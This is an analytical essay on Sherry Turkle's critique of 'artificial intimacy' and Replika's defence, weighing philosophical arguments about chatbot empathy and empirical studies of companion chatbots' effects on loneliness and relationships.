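# Sherry Turkle's critique of artificial intimacy and the defence of Replika

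## Turkle, Replika and the idea of artificial intimacy

Artificial intimacy is Sherry Turkle's name for relationships with machines that perform care, friendship or love without feeling any. Turkle is a sociologist and licensed clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she has studied people and their computers since the 1970s. Her recent work concerns companion chatbots, which companies sell, or people use, as friends, partners or confidants. One of the best known is Replika, an app that the Moscow-born entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda launched in 2017 and that Turkle has used as an example since 2020. Turkle thinks such programs offer counterfeit care, and that people who get used to it become worse at caring for one another. Kuyda thinks a well-made companion can help people out of loneliness.

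### From ELIZA to the robot seal

In 1976 Turkle was teaching courses on computers and society with Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who had written the program ELIZA a decade earlier. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. It matched strings of text and substituted others, so a remark about an infuriating mother might produce a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum's students were eager to chat with it, and some wanted to be alone with it. According to Quartz (2017), even people who had watched him write the code reported a meaningful, therapeutic experience. This appalled Weizenbaum, who became an early and outspoken critic of artificial intelligence.

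The ELIZA effect, as most people use the term, is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it answers in human language. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) argued instead that students' trust in ELIZA came from "their lack of trust in the people who would understand" and had little to do with what they thought the program would understand. She reports a graduate student who would have traded in her boyfriend for a sophisticated robot if it produced "caring behavior." If Turkle is right, reminding people that they are talking to a program will do little good, because most of them already know.

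At first Turkle thought ELIZA was about as threatening as an interactive diary, since its users could see the gap between program and person and chose to bridge it. Toys changed her mind. From 1997 she did fieldwork on what she calls relational artifacts, objects that appear to have feelings and needs. The Tamagotchi, that year's holiday craze, was a creature on a tiny screen inside a plastic egg. Its owner had to feed, clean and amuse it or it would die, and children made their parents look after it during school hours. Turkle concluded that looking after a thing is enough to make people love it, however simple it is.

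Her other studies support this. Thirty children of elementary-school age took home a Furby, a furry robot that starts out speaking "Furbish" and gradually switches to English on a preset schedule. Most of the children were convinced that they had taught it English. When the toys began to break, most refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured." At MIT in 2001, thirty children aged 5 to 13 met a humanoid robot named Cog. Its main developer, Brian Scassellati, then spent half an hour showing each child how it worked, including the instructions scrolling on a computer screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. This is probably the most telling of the studies for the later argument about chatbots, because the children had just seen how Cog worked and it made so little difference.

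Turkle and her colleagues also took robots into nursing homes in Massachusetts. One was Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch and turns towards voices. A 72-year-old woman named Ruth, whose son had broken off contact with her, decided that Paro was as depressed as she was. She comforted the seal by stroking it and telling it that things were tough, and this comforted her too. Turkle accepts that Ruth was comforted, but asks what that comfort is worth when the seal "understands nothing, senses nothing, and cares nothing" for the person holding it.

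Turkle distinguishes relational artifacts from the teddy bears children have always loved, because a teddy bear just sits there and the child has to supply its feelings. A relational artifact calls out "Hug me!" or cries until someone picks it up. It makes eye contact and follows a person around the room, and people respond to such signals before thinking about them. Turkle calls these signals "Darwinian buttons," on the theory that humans evolved in a world where anything that behaved this way was alive.

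The fieldwork is good evidence that people quickly become attached to very simple machines, but much weaker evidence of harm. The groups were small, the findings are mostly observations and remarks, and Turkle reports no measure of whether anyone's friendships or family ties suffered. In 2007 she left the matter open, asking whether such attachments might feel good and still be "bad for us as moral beings."

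### How the phrase took hold

Turkle (2018) brought the term "artificial intimacy" to wide notice in *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, a New York Times essay of 11 August 2018 that called it "yet another form of A.I." The essay argues that machines have not lived a human life and feel nothing of the losses people describe to them, so whatever they provide does not deserve the name of intimacy. Turkle already assumed that people would accept it anyway, so the title is not the failed forecast it now looks like. She described how the case for companion robots shifts. At first, robots are said to be better than nothing, because there are too few people to look after the old and the lonely. Before long, they are said to be better than anything, because a robot will not leave you or die.

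Turkle began writing about Replika during the pandemic, after a New York Times reporter called to ask about a surge in conversations with the app. Isolated herself, she tried it and was unimpressed. In a 2020 essay about this for MIT Technology Review, she used the term "pretend empathy" for what such machines give, which is caring words with no experience or concern for the user behind them. She stated the idea most plainly later, in the preface to the tenth-anniversary edition of her book on conversation. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle wrote that chatbots work by predicting the next words in a sentence and that "all they can deliver is a performance of empathy." In the same preface, she lists the roles chatbots now play, "mentors, best friends, even lovers," in which they offer artificial intimacy.

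Chatbots had become much better by November 2023, when Turkle gave a Harvard lecture titled *Artificial Intimacy* (2023). In it she added the question of what people are for. In a keynote soon afterwards, as reported in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she accepted many uses for artificial intelligence but firmly rejected friendship as one of them. In March 2024 she published an essay for MIT, "Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?" According to the summary in GiveCare Wiki's *Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?*, the essay discusses Replika alongside the Chinese companion Xiaoice, the therapy program Woebot and ChatGPT. By this point her critique covered general-purpose assistants that people confide in, as well as companion apps.

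That June she demonstrated ChatGPT's new voice at her college reunion. She told it that many classmates had died or lost partners and that she had not slept, and a warm male voice urged her to take care of herself. Turkle admits she was taken aback: "It's just too good." She spent the rest of the talk explaining why such a program cannot know anyone. Over the following days her classmates asked her to help them install it. In 2020 she could point to a chatbot that bungled a simple conversation about feelings, but that objection has lost most of its force now that a program can respond this well. Her argument now rests on the claim that even a flawless performance would have nobody behind it.

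Turkle makes her case most fully in *Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk to Machines*, which Little, Brown and Company published on 29 September 2026. The 288-page book follows the habit of talking to machines through a human life, from a child's first attachments to the way people face death. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) recounts an experiment Turkle tried on herself. Her mother, Harriet, had died of cancer in 1968 after hiding the illness from her. Turkle's research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's memoir and told it to play Harriet. Although the replies were sentimental and full of clichés, and Turkle knew exactly what was producing them, she kept asking questions, including why her mother had left her father.

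Around the book's publication, Turkle told Laine Perfas (2026) in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?* that "using the first person is the original sin of chatbots." A program that writes "I" encourages readers to suppose that the word refers to somebody.

### Replika

According to Quartz, Kuyda befriended Roman Mazurenko, who threw Moscow's best parties, when she was a young lifestyle reporter there and wanted to write a cover story about him. She later moved to San Francisco and founded Luka, a company that made a chatbot-based assistant. She had not set out to build a companion. In late 2015 a hit-and-run driver in Moscow killed Mazurenko, who was 34. Kuyda reread the thousands of messages they had exchanged, then used them to train a neural network to write the way he had. Luka put the resulting bot in its app for anyone to try, and strangers wrote in asking for bots of people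 they had lost, or of themselves.

Luka released Replika on 13 March 2017. The first version was meant to become a copy of its user. It asked questions and learned the user's tone from the answers, and the company hoped it would one day make appointments on the user's behalf. In a "daily session," it also asked users to describe the best part of their day and rate their mood from 1 to 10. Some early users cared more about the questions than about the copy. People told the company that they had few others who would listen, and one wrote that talking to the bot had been a rare bright spot while they were considering suicide. Luka had listed companionship for the lonely among several possible uses, and it became the main one.

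By 2020, new users chose a name, gender and look for their Replika, then started typing. In *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, an October 2025 interview with Rödder, Kuyda described the product as therapist, friend and partner in one, and said that Replika tells its users it is an AI. The company was then testing a version that could connect to a user's email, calendar, music and purchases. Basic use is free, but the free version restricts pornographic content, and people who want an intimate relationship with their Replika have to pay. Kuyda said "only a small number" do, while Rödder pointed to the many such accounts on Reddit, but neither had a figure.

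The company says that Replika has over 30 million users. Judging by Kuyda's biography in Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend*, this is a running total since 2017, so it does not show how many people still use the app. Turkle's 2024 MIT essay gave much smaller numbers, according to GiveCare Wiki: 2 million total users, including 250,000 who paid. Different ways of counting probably explain more of the gap than growth does, since MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that millions had already downloaded the app.

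Kuyda stepped down as Replika's chief executive in early 2025, by Rödder's account, to found a software company called Wabi. Dmytro Klochko has led Replika since that year, and Kuyda remains an adviser. The exact date is uncertain, because TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash, AI psychosis* (2025) still calls her chief executive that August. The digest also reports her explanation that the company kept a language model from 2020 running because some users refused to part with it.

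There is little more recent news of the app. According to Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026), a Spanish-language article from September, Replika says it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings against emotional dependence, though users on its forums still describe strong feelings for their companions. Kuyda has turned to software for groups, and in October 2026 she opened Wabi's shared assistant to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026).

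### Two claims, and no debate

Turkle makes two claims. The first is that a chatbot's care is false. "There is nobody there who cares about you," she told Laine Perfas. The second is that accepting false care damages relationships between people, in more than one way. It changes the standards people apply to each other. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. It also weakens their social skills. The publisher's summary, reproduced in MIT STS's *Artificial Intimacy*, warns that relationships with machines give no practice in getting along with people.

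Turkle often doesn't separate these claims, but the first could be true and the second false. A widower might talk every night to a program that feels nothing, be comforted, and see his friends exactly as often as before. Whether the care is false depends on what empathy is and whether a machine could have it, which surveys of contented users can't settle. Whether companions do damage is mostly a question of fact. It depends on whether a companion is a substitute, which replaces contact with people, or a complement, which adds to that contact or encourages it. Randomised trials can help answer this, because researchers assign people by chance to use a chatbot or not, and so can credit later differences between the groups to the chatbot. But even a reassuring trial would leave part of the second claim untested, because loneliness scales don't measure the harm Turkle described in 2020, when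 she wrote that people who feel better for receiving pretend empathy have put themselves in a situation that "diminishes us."

Turkle criticises Replika by name, but as far as the public record shows, Kuyda has not answered her criticisms directly. Kuyda replies to critics in general. When Rödder raised the warnings of "many experts" about isolation, Kuyda granted that the risk was big, compared the technology to a knife, and said that criticism alone "doesn't build anything." Turkle's name did not come up. It would be a mistake to read Kuyda's concessions as concessions to Turkle, or to fault her for not answering arguments that nobody had put to her.

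Turkle has spent her career studying what machines do to the people who use them, while Kuyda wants to know how to build a machine that does them good. Still, their views overlap more than one might expect. Kuyda does not claim that a Replika is a person; she says people have deep relationships with dogs and cats, which are not human either. Both also believe that the loneliness predates companion apps. Turkle blames social media and cuts to therapy and social services, and wants the money and effort to go back into places where people meet. Kuyda thinks the apps themselves can be part of the solution.

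## Why Turkle calls a chatbot's care pretend empathy

Turkle's argument that a chatbot's care is false starts with how people become attached to machines. In her 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review, she wrote that people "love what we nurture," which she had learned from watching families with digital pets. People who look after a machine that needs attention become attached to it, then assume that it cares about them in return. Turkle thinks only this assumption is mistaken. Their attachment is real, but the machine has no body, has never lived a life and isn't affected by what happens to them.

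The part about nurture fits a Tamagotchi, which needs feeding, better than it fits ChatGPT, which doesn't. Replika falls in between, since users name it and choose its looks, and it may tell them it gets lonely. Attachment to a general-purpose assistant has to come mostly from the way it talks, which may be why Turkle now emphasizes the word "I" so much.

In her tenth-anniversary preface, Turkle defines empathy as putting yourself in someone's place, caring that you are there, and committing to "stay the course." A program that produces perfect words of sympathy meets no part of that definition. It has no childhood or marriage to draw on, and it loses nothing when the conversation ends. She told Laine Perfas that once you get up from the screen, "it doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself."

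Turkle tends to pair two objections, that a chatbot has not lived a human life and that it has no stake in what happens to the user. The second is more serious. People often take comfort from someone who has not been through the same thing. A friend without children can sit up all night with a grieving parent, and nobody would call that friend's empathy pretend, because the friend cares what happens to the parent. A chatbot doesn't care what happens to the user. So when Turkle advised people in 2020 not to share their fears of covid with a machine that has no body, she relied on the weaker objection.

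Turkle's disagreement with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also depends on this point. In autumn 2023 he told her that a chatbot therapist would have access to every paper on anxiety and know everything the greatest therapists had ever said about depression. She was stunned, because she thought a machine had no standing at all in therapy. If patients mainly want good advice, Schmidt has a point, and it hardly matters that the chatbot has never been anxious. Turkle's objection holds only if patients also want somebody to care about their trouble.

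### The word "I" and the Turing test

Turkle writes in her 2026 book that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception," a line Jeannette Cooperman quotes in an August 2026 essay about the book. Turkle calls this the original sin of artificial intimacy. The label is understandable, because a sentence such as "I care about you" both claims to care and assumes that there is somebody to do the caring. A listener who doubts the claim may still accept that assumption.

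Turkle argues that chatbots raise a worry that naming a car does not, because the car's owner is projecting a personality onto something inert, while chatbots "demand to be treated as sentient and caring." She describes an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who uses the same phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT, and who sees them all as personalities he can reach by phone. He illustrates her point better than most adult users would, because he seems to be mistaken about what he is talking to.

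Kuyda answers the charge of deception by saying that Replika tells its users it is an AI and, as she put it to Rödder, "doesn't need to pretend to be human." That is a good answer to the fear that users think a person is typing. But a program that truthfully says it is an AI can still claim to be lonely. Turkle objects to that claim, which is no truer because the program has disclosed that it is an AI.

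Turkle objects to judging a chatbot's empathy by how well it performs. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed counting a machine as intelligent if people talking to it could not tell it from a human. Turkle says chatbots now pass a "Turing test for empathy," because they fool people into thinking they listen and care. In her view this was always the wrong kind of test, "a metric of behavior, not of essence or authenticity."

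Her suspicion of such tests goes back to the late 1970s, when the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson visited MIT and asked her what a humanist was doing at an engineering school. She said she was studying how computers change people's ideas about themselves. "Engineers, they're not convinced that people have an interior," he told her. Turkle fears that everyone is now coming to share the engineers' view. If people agree to call a chatbot empathic because it says the right things, they may come to think that empathy is only saying the right things.

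Turkle rejects behavioural tests, though, so she has to be careful with behavioural evidence. If a program says it is lonely but plainly doesn't understand loneliness, that is evidence against its claim. But an improved program would no longer provide that evidence, and Turkle would still call its empathy pretend.

### "Warm and fuzzy"

In 2020 Turkle created a female Replika, named it Kate and resolved to be sincere about her biggest problem, which was being alone in quarantine. She asked whether Kate got lonely, and it said it sometimes did. When she asked what that felt like, it replied, "It feels warm and fuzzy." Turkle concluded in MIT Technology Review that the chatbot "had no idea, no experience, of what it was talking about," and so had misidentified the feeling she was trying to convey.

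The exchange is funny and makes her point quickly, but Turkle treats the bad answer as a consequence of having no experience. People have written a great deal about loneliness, and a model trained on enough of that writing can describe the feeling well without having had it. She had told the reporter in 2020 that Replika, "no matter how clever, can only disorient and disappoint," but the classmates who asked for ChatGPT after her 2024 reunion talk were evidently not disappointed.

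Turkle's other objection is that Kate could not feel lonely. A better answer from Kate would not have resolved this. In Turkle's view, it would have made matters worse, because a moving description of loneliness is harder to see through than a silly one. In the abstract of her 2023 Harvard lecture, she wrote that "no matter how convincing," these programs can only simulate, because they have not experienced the course of a human life.

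Turkle's reason, that chatbots have not known the arc of human life, is too broad. It also applies to dogs, and few owners think their dog's affection is simulated. Kuyda, who compares Replika to a pet, is right that a companion needn't be human, or understand what a divorce is, for the relationship to be worth having. But a dog is pleased when its owner comes home and miserable when left alone for too long. It has the stake in the relationship that Turkle finds missing in chatbots, so the comparison helps Kuyda only if a companion with no feelings can be as good as one with simple feelings. Turkle's argument would be stronger if she dropped the arc of human life and said that a chatbot feels nothing, though she would have to give up that claim if someone built a machine that did feel.

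Kuyda's second comparison, from an August 2024 interview with The Verge, is with therapists, whose clients benefit from empathy they pay for. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks payment spoils care, but Turkle, herself a clinical psychologist, doesn't think that. The fee pays for an hour of the therapist's time, during which the therapist may be moved or worried, and may still be worrying that evening. Some therapists no doubt feel nothing and say the right things anyway, and their clients may get better. Kuyda needs to compare Replika with those therapists, which is much less flattering to it.

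### Knowing better

Telling people that a chatbot is not a person would not solve the problem, because some users already know it. Libby Francola, a 32-year-old who managed a call-centre team in the Houston area, found Replika in the spring of 2020, after her first serious relationship in five years ended. She spent a day typing to it about her problems, and the next day began paying $8 a month to speak to it aloud. She called it Micah, the name of an imaginary boyfriend from when she was young. She said she never took it for a person, but over time "the lines get a little blurred." She felt less depressed, and she also wished that Micah could hold her hand.

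Turkle has felt drawn to such machines herself. Big Think's *Robots That Seduce Us* describes her first meeting with Cog, an MIT robot that turned towards whoever was speaking. To her surprise, she badly wanted it to pay attention to her and not to a colleague who was there. Decades later, ChatGPT's imitation of her mother was harder to resist. It could bring up summers at Rockaway and the Christmas lights that she and her mother, though Jewish, used to go and see. According to So, when Turkle asked whether her mother was safe in the afterlife, the program described a quiet, warm morning by the sea, and she could not take her eyes off the screen.

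Kuyda had gone through something similar after Mazurenko's death, when, Rödder writes, she began coding his bot out of grief. Neither woman believed that the dead were answering. Turkle came away alarmed at how strongly a poor imitation could affect her, while Kuyda had found a way to grieve and went on to build a company around talking to machines. The bots' different sources may explain some of this contrast. Kuyda's used Mazurenko's own messages, while Turkle's used a book by Turkle, so at best it could repeat her own memories in somebody else's voice. Two people's experiences can't show whether such bots help the bereaved, but they do show that an expert who knows she is talking to a machine can still be drawn in.

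This makes some of Turkle's advice look weak. In NPR's *If bot relationship feels real, should we care it’s not*, she recommends that users continually remind themselves that they are talking to a program and that "there is nobody home." The reminder may keep people from acting on their feelings, for example by leaving a spouse for a chatbot, but it won't change the feelings much.

It also makes the word "deception" harder to apply. Francola and Turkle were not deceived in the way the boy in Chicago was. For adults like them, Turkle has to argue that comfort can be false even when the person receiving it knows where it comes from. Her opponents think she is wrong about this.

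### Is a good performance enough?

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, has defended friendship with robots for years. In a 2017 essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he starts from Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful, friends who are fun and friends of the best kind, who share values and make each other better. Philosophers usually say the best kind requires mutual concern, honesty, rough equality and varied shared activities. A robot seems to fail the first requirement because it has no concerns to share.

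Danaher replies that nobody has ever had direct access to a friend's inner life. "All we ever have to go on is their performance," he writes. If a robot consistently behaved like a devoted friend over time, people would have the same grounds for calling it a friend as they have for calling each other friends. In 2017 he thought robots did not yet perform well enough, and he admitted that the argument was "a tough sell." In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he defends the conclusion more firmly and argues that robots can plausibly be friends in Aristotle's highest sense.

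The argument moves from how people detect care to what care is. People can tell that a friend is in pain only from what the friend says and does, but the pain is not the wincing. Danaher himself says that finding out a close friend has been lying is much worse than finding out the same about a tennis partner, which is hard to explain if people want only a good performance from a friend. He could answer that lying is itself bad behaviour, so a liar's performance was never consistent. Even then, behaviour is weaker evidence of care in a machine. When a friend says something kind, the most likely explanation is usually that the friend cares, but a chatbot trained on human conversation would produce the same words whether it cared or not.

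Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, objects to the argument on different grounds. Danaher and others who defend robot friendship compare friends to actors, because friends nod along to dull stories and keep unkind opinions to themselves. They take the comparison from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described much of everyday life as theatre. Coggins, a philosopher at Radboud University, thinks they have misread him. She imagines a gay man who passes as straight at work and one day tells a colleague he trusts that he is gay. He stops performing at that moment, which makes the friendship possible. She argues that friends have to tell each other something true about their lives, and that a robot has no life to talk about. Kate's remark about getting lonely would be a good example of an invented life.

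Her account of how friendships begin is convincing, but she assumes that machines lack experience, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. Ryland takes a more modest position in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, arguing that friendship comes in degrees and that people can have some degree of it with robots now, without deception. Danaher's similar fallback is that useful and enjoyable friendships don't have to be mutual, so a robot could offer those even if it could never be a friend of the best kind. This is compatible with Turkle's claim about false care, as long as nobody describes the enjoyment as being cared for.

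### Empathy without an empathiser

Psychologists have mostly asked whether a chatbot's expressions of empathy do people good. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues take this approach in their 2024 article *In praise of empathic AI*, and decline to discuss whether a machine can really be empathic. When they tried ChatGPT with prompts based on classic experiments, its expressions of sympathy didn't weaken over time as a person's do, and it didn't favour one group over another. They also cite a study in which health professionals preferred ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions over doctors' replies, for both quality and bedside manner. They caution that these were onlookers' opinions, and that researchers still had to ask the recipients.

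They are closer to Turkle on honesty than their title suggests. They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to offer empathic AI without telling users what it is. They also noticed that ChatGPT would tell users it could not share feelings as humans do while using words that suggested it was sharing theirs, and they wondered how much such disclaimers matter. They differ from Turkle on what empathy is for. Their case assumes only that feeling heard is good for people, whoever or whatever does the hearing, while Turkle denies that feeling better is enough.

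The psychologist Anat Perry, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, agrees with Turkle for her own reasons. She set out her view in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), which Inzlicht and his co-authors cite for the idea that people feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them. In a February 2026 talk, reported in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), Perry said that human empathy is worth more than a machine's partly because humans have limited time and energy. Empathy also indicates what to expect from someone, since a colleague who is unexpectedly kind today may well become a friend. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she argues that empathy loses this function when it takes little effort or is automated.

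Perry's argument has the advantage over Turkle's of not depending on whether machines feel anything. A chatbot that felt real concern for a million users at once would still give up nothing to listen to any one of them. But sacrifice can't be all that makes empathy valuable. Some people are kind without effort, and a retired neighbour with plenty of free time can be a great comfort.

Perry, her doctoral student Matan Rubin and their colleagues tested how much the source matters in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). According to European Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, they ran nine studies in which over 6,000 participants rated AI-written replies that were attributed to either a person or an AI. People found the same words more supportive and caring when they thought a human had written them.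 Even participants who only suspected that the human had used AI gave lower ratings.

One of the studies varied the kind of empathy in the reply, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The label made almost no difference when the reply showed an understanding of the person's situation, but it mattered when the reply claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. Ordinary people seem willing to believe that a machine understands them, but not that it cares. This supports Turkle's point that a chatbot has nothing at stake, but gives less support to her claim that it can't put itself in anyone's place.

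*Do people want empathy from AI?*, published by Springer Nature Communities, describes other experiments, in which participants could choose whether a human or an AI would respond to an emotional situation, sometimes one from their own lives. The humans included trained crisis responders. Most people preferred a human, but those who chose the AI rated its reply as more empathic and felt more heard. They may have liked AI to begin with, which could have raised their ratings. The results don't contradict Perry's, because her team kept the words the same and changed only the label. Here the words differed too, and chatbots are very good at writing sympathetic messages.

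Turkle can't rely heavily on either set of ratings, because she has rejected the idea that empathy is whatever people perceive as empathic. The participants were also mostly judging short exchanges with a stranger or a program that was new to them. Francola knew what Replika was on the first day, but it seemed more human to her the more she used it.

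## Whether companion chatbots weaken human relationships

In 2020, Steve Johnson, an officer with the Texas National Guard, talked about his personal life with a Replika, although he could also talk to his wife. He sometimes felt guilty about putting more of his emotions on his wife at the end of the day, and sometimes he didn't want to invest in anybody. "You want the return without too much investment," he said.

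Johnson's remark captures much of why Turkle thinks pretend empathy does damage. She argues that people turn to a chatbot because it is better than nothing, then find that they prefer it. If she is right, chatbot use is likely to spread from people who have nobody to people like Johnson, and users are likely to see less of other people over time.

Turkle thinks people prefer chatbots because they feel safe. According to Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot*, people tell her that others judge and abandon them, while a chatbot is "a sure thing." But she told NPR, in an interview that WFDD carried, that vulnerability "is really where empathy is born." A man who admits to a friend that he is frightened takes a risk, and the friend has to work out how to respond. If he tells a chatbot instead, neither he nor his friend gets that practice. If Turkle is right, users will confide less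 in their friends.

Turkle's critique also implies that chatbot users will grow less satisfied with their human relationships. She told Hayes that pretend empathy becomes "empathy enough," and that users then find fault with people who are less reliably supportive. This could happen even to users who see their friends as often as before. Finally, the critique implies that people who practise empathy less will lose some of it and so get worse at comforting others.

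Any of these steps could happen without the next. Johnson may have been better company for his wife after unburdening himself elsewhere. Some companions also create friction. Libby Francola argued with Micah, her Replika, and liked that it told her things she didn't want to hear. But she also thought an app could end up "replacing real people," and that this would be dangerous.

### Turkle's interviews and her reviewers

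Turkle, an ethnographer, told Kane, DelViscio and colleagues in *Are AI chatbots making us less human?* that she has studied people in homes, schools and workplaces, and has interviewed hundreds of people about chatbots. One was a man in a stable marriage who had a chatbot "girlfriend." He respected his wife, but she was busy with their children and he felt the romance had gone. The chatbot's replies expressed interest in his fears and ideas, and sexual interest in him.

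Interviews like this are good at showing how a person comes to prefer a machine, including reasons that a questionnaire would miss. But they can't show what would have happened without the machine. This man says his marriage had cooled before he started using the chatbot. Without it, he might have talked to his wife, had an affair, or done nothing. The interviews also can't show how common his case is, because people with a dull, useful chatbot habit have less to tell an interviewer.

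The review extracts on Turkle's website mostly praise *Artificial Intimacy*, though an author's site is unlikely to include bad reviews. The Financial Times credits her with grounding the book in academic literature and mentions its "often haunting vignettes." In her New York Times review, quoted in MIT News' *Why Confiding Your Woes to a Robot Isn’t Going to Help*, Jennifer Szalai writes that people have let chatbots into "some of the most private recesses of our emotional lives." The newspaper's extract on Turkle's site says that Turkle's warning about "passivity and post-truth" rings "terribly true." This is a judgement about whether the book is convincing, and vivid cases can convince readers even if they aren't typical.

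Gleick opens his review, *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who came to regard the chatbot Claude as a friend. Dawkins wrote that he kept his doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. Gleick rightly treats this as a case of the ELIZA effect, but it does not show a chatbot weakening human relationships. If anything, Dawkins was more considerate of Claude than he needed to be, and nothing in the story suggests that he had become less considerate of people.

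### Giving people a companion

Kuyda told Rödder that a study done with Harvard and published in Nature shows that Replika can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts. She seems to be conflating two papers. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika and published the results in 2024 in npj Mental Health Research, a journal from Nature's publisher. According to WFDD, 3% of the students said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

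That is about 30 people, and it matters a great deal if even a few of them are right about the cause. But the survey had no control group, so it can't show how many would have improved anyway, and it missed students who had tried Replika and stopped using it. Individual tragedies have the same limitation as evidence against companion chatbots. The families of two young men who took their own lives have sued the makers of ChatGPT and Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. Those cases raise serious questions about safety but can't show whether companions prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

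The Harvard paper is probably *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In their experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They also followed users for a week and found that the conversations reduced loneliness each day. This is good evidence that a chatbot is better than nothing, which Turkle largely grants, but a week is too short to show whether people drift away from their friends.

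Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika itself for longer. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with it or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Turkle might say that the chatbot had left people lacking human contact, while Kuyda might say that it had encouraged them to seek it. The scale measured only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, so the result doesn't favour either interpretation.

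Users who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported better effects on their relationships with family and friends, the opposite of what Turkle would expect. However, their scores on the separate social health scale showed no such pattern, so they may have credited Replika with these benefits just because they liked it. The participants did not get hooked on the companion either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later.

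The result counts against any claim that Replika quickly damages an ordinary person's social life, though the trial was small enough to miss a modest effect. It is weaker evidence about the people Turkle worries about. The participants talked to Replika because researchers paid them to, which is very different from downloading it after a divorce and talking to it until two in the morning.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger British experiment on the effects of making a chatbot friendlier. The researchers altered the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and personal. They assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

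The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and increased their wish for future AI companionship by about as much. They neither improved nor harmed emotional health or social health, a measure that combined loneliness with social ties. People who discussed their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss British politics.

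These results partly support Turkle. Participants wanted more of a chatbot that was doing them no lasting good, and 23% came to want it more while liking it less. But the results count against her idea that people find the machine better and better. On the first day, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, and by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. On this evidence, a companion chatbot is more a short-lived pleasure than a rival to a spouse. However, four weeks is a short time, and the main comparison was between warm and cold chatbots, with nobody randomly assigned to go without one.

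### Heavy users

Studies of heavy use have found worse outcomes. In a four-week trial in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT in different ways, by text or by voice, about personal or impersonal subjects. Those who talked most tended to be lonelier at the end, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with people. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the differences, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The trial also had no control group, as Guingrich and Graziano note.

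The longest study has the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship at the end, even after accounting for how much they had already used it that way. This fits Turkle's idea of a slide better than any result from the short trials. At the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots also spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

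The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. They may be right, but they measured time with people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell after chatbot use rose. People who moved to a new city, knew nobody and started talking to a chatbot every night would show the same pattern. The associations were also small, and heavy early use had no direct link to later well-being after adjusting for earlier well-being and later chatbot use. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return for the second survey, and the heaviest users were among the least likely to return.

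### Taking the chatbot away

The best evidence for Turkle comes from an experiment on general AI assistants rather than companion chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and randomly blocked their access to AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Because the participants already used ChatGPT regularly, the trial could show how their existing use had been affecting them, which is hard to learn by giving a chatbot to new users.

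The people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and the gap in time spent socialising widened over time. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely, though they also said they were still using AI less. Their mood and general well-being did not change.

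Some 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some of them asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. ChatGPT seems to have reduced their contact with people because it was useful, and its pretend empathy seems to have had little to do with it. Turkle would then be right that talking to machines crowds out talking to people, but for a more ordinary reason than the one she gives.

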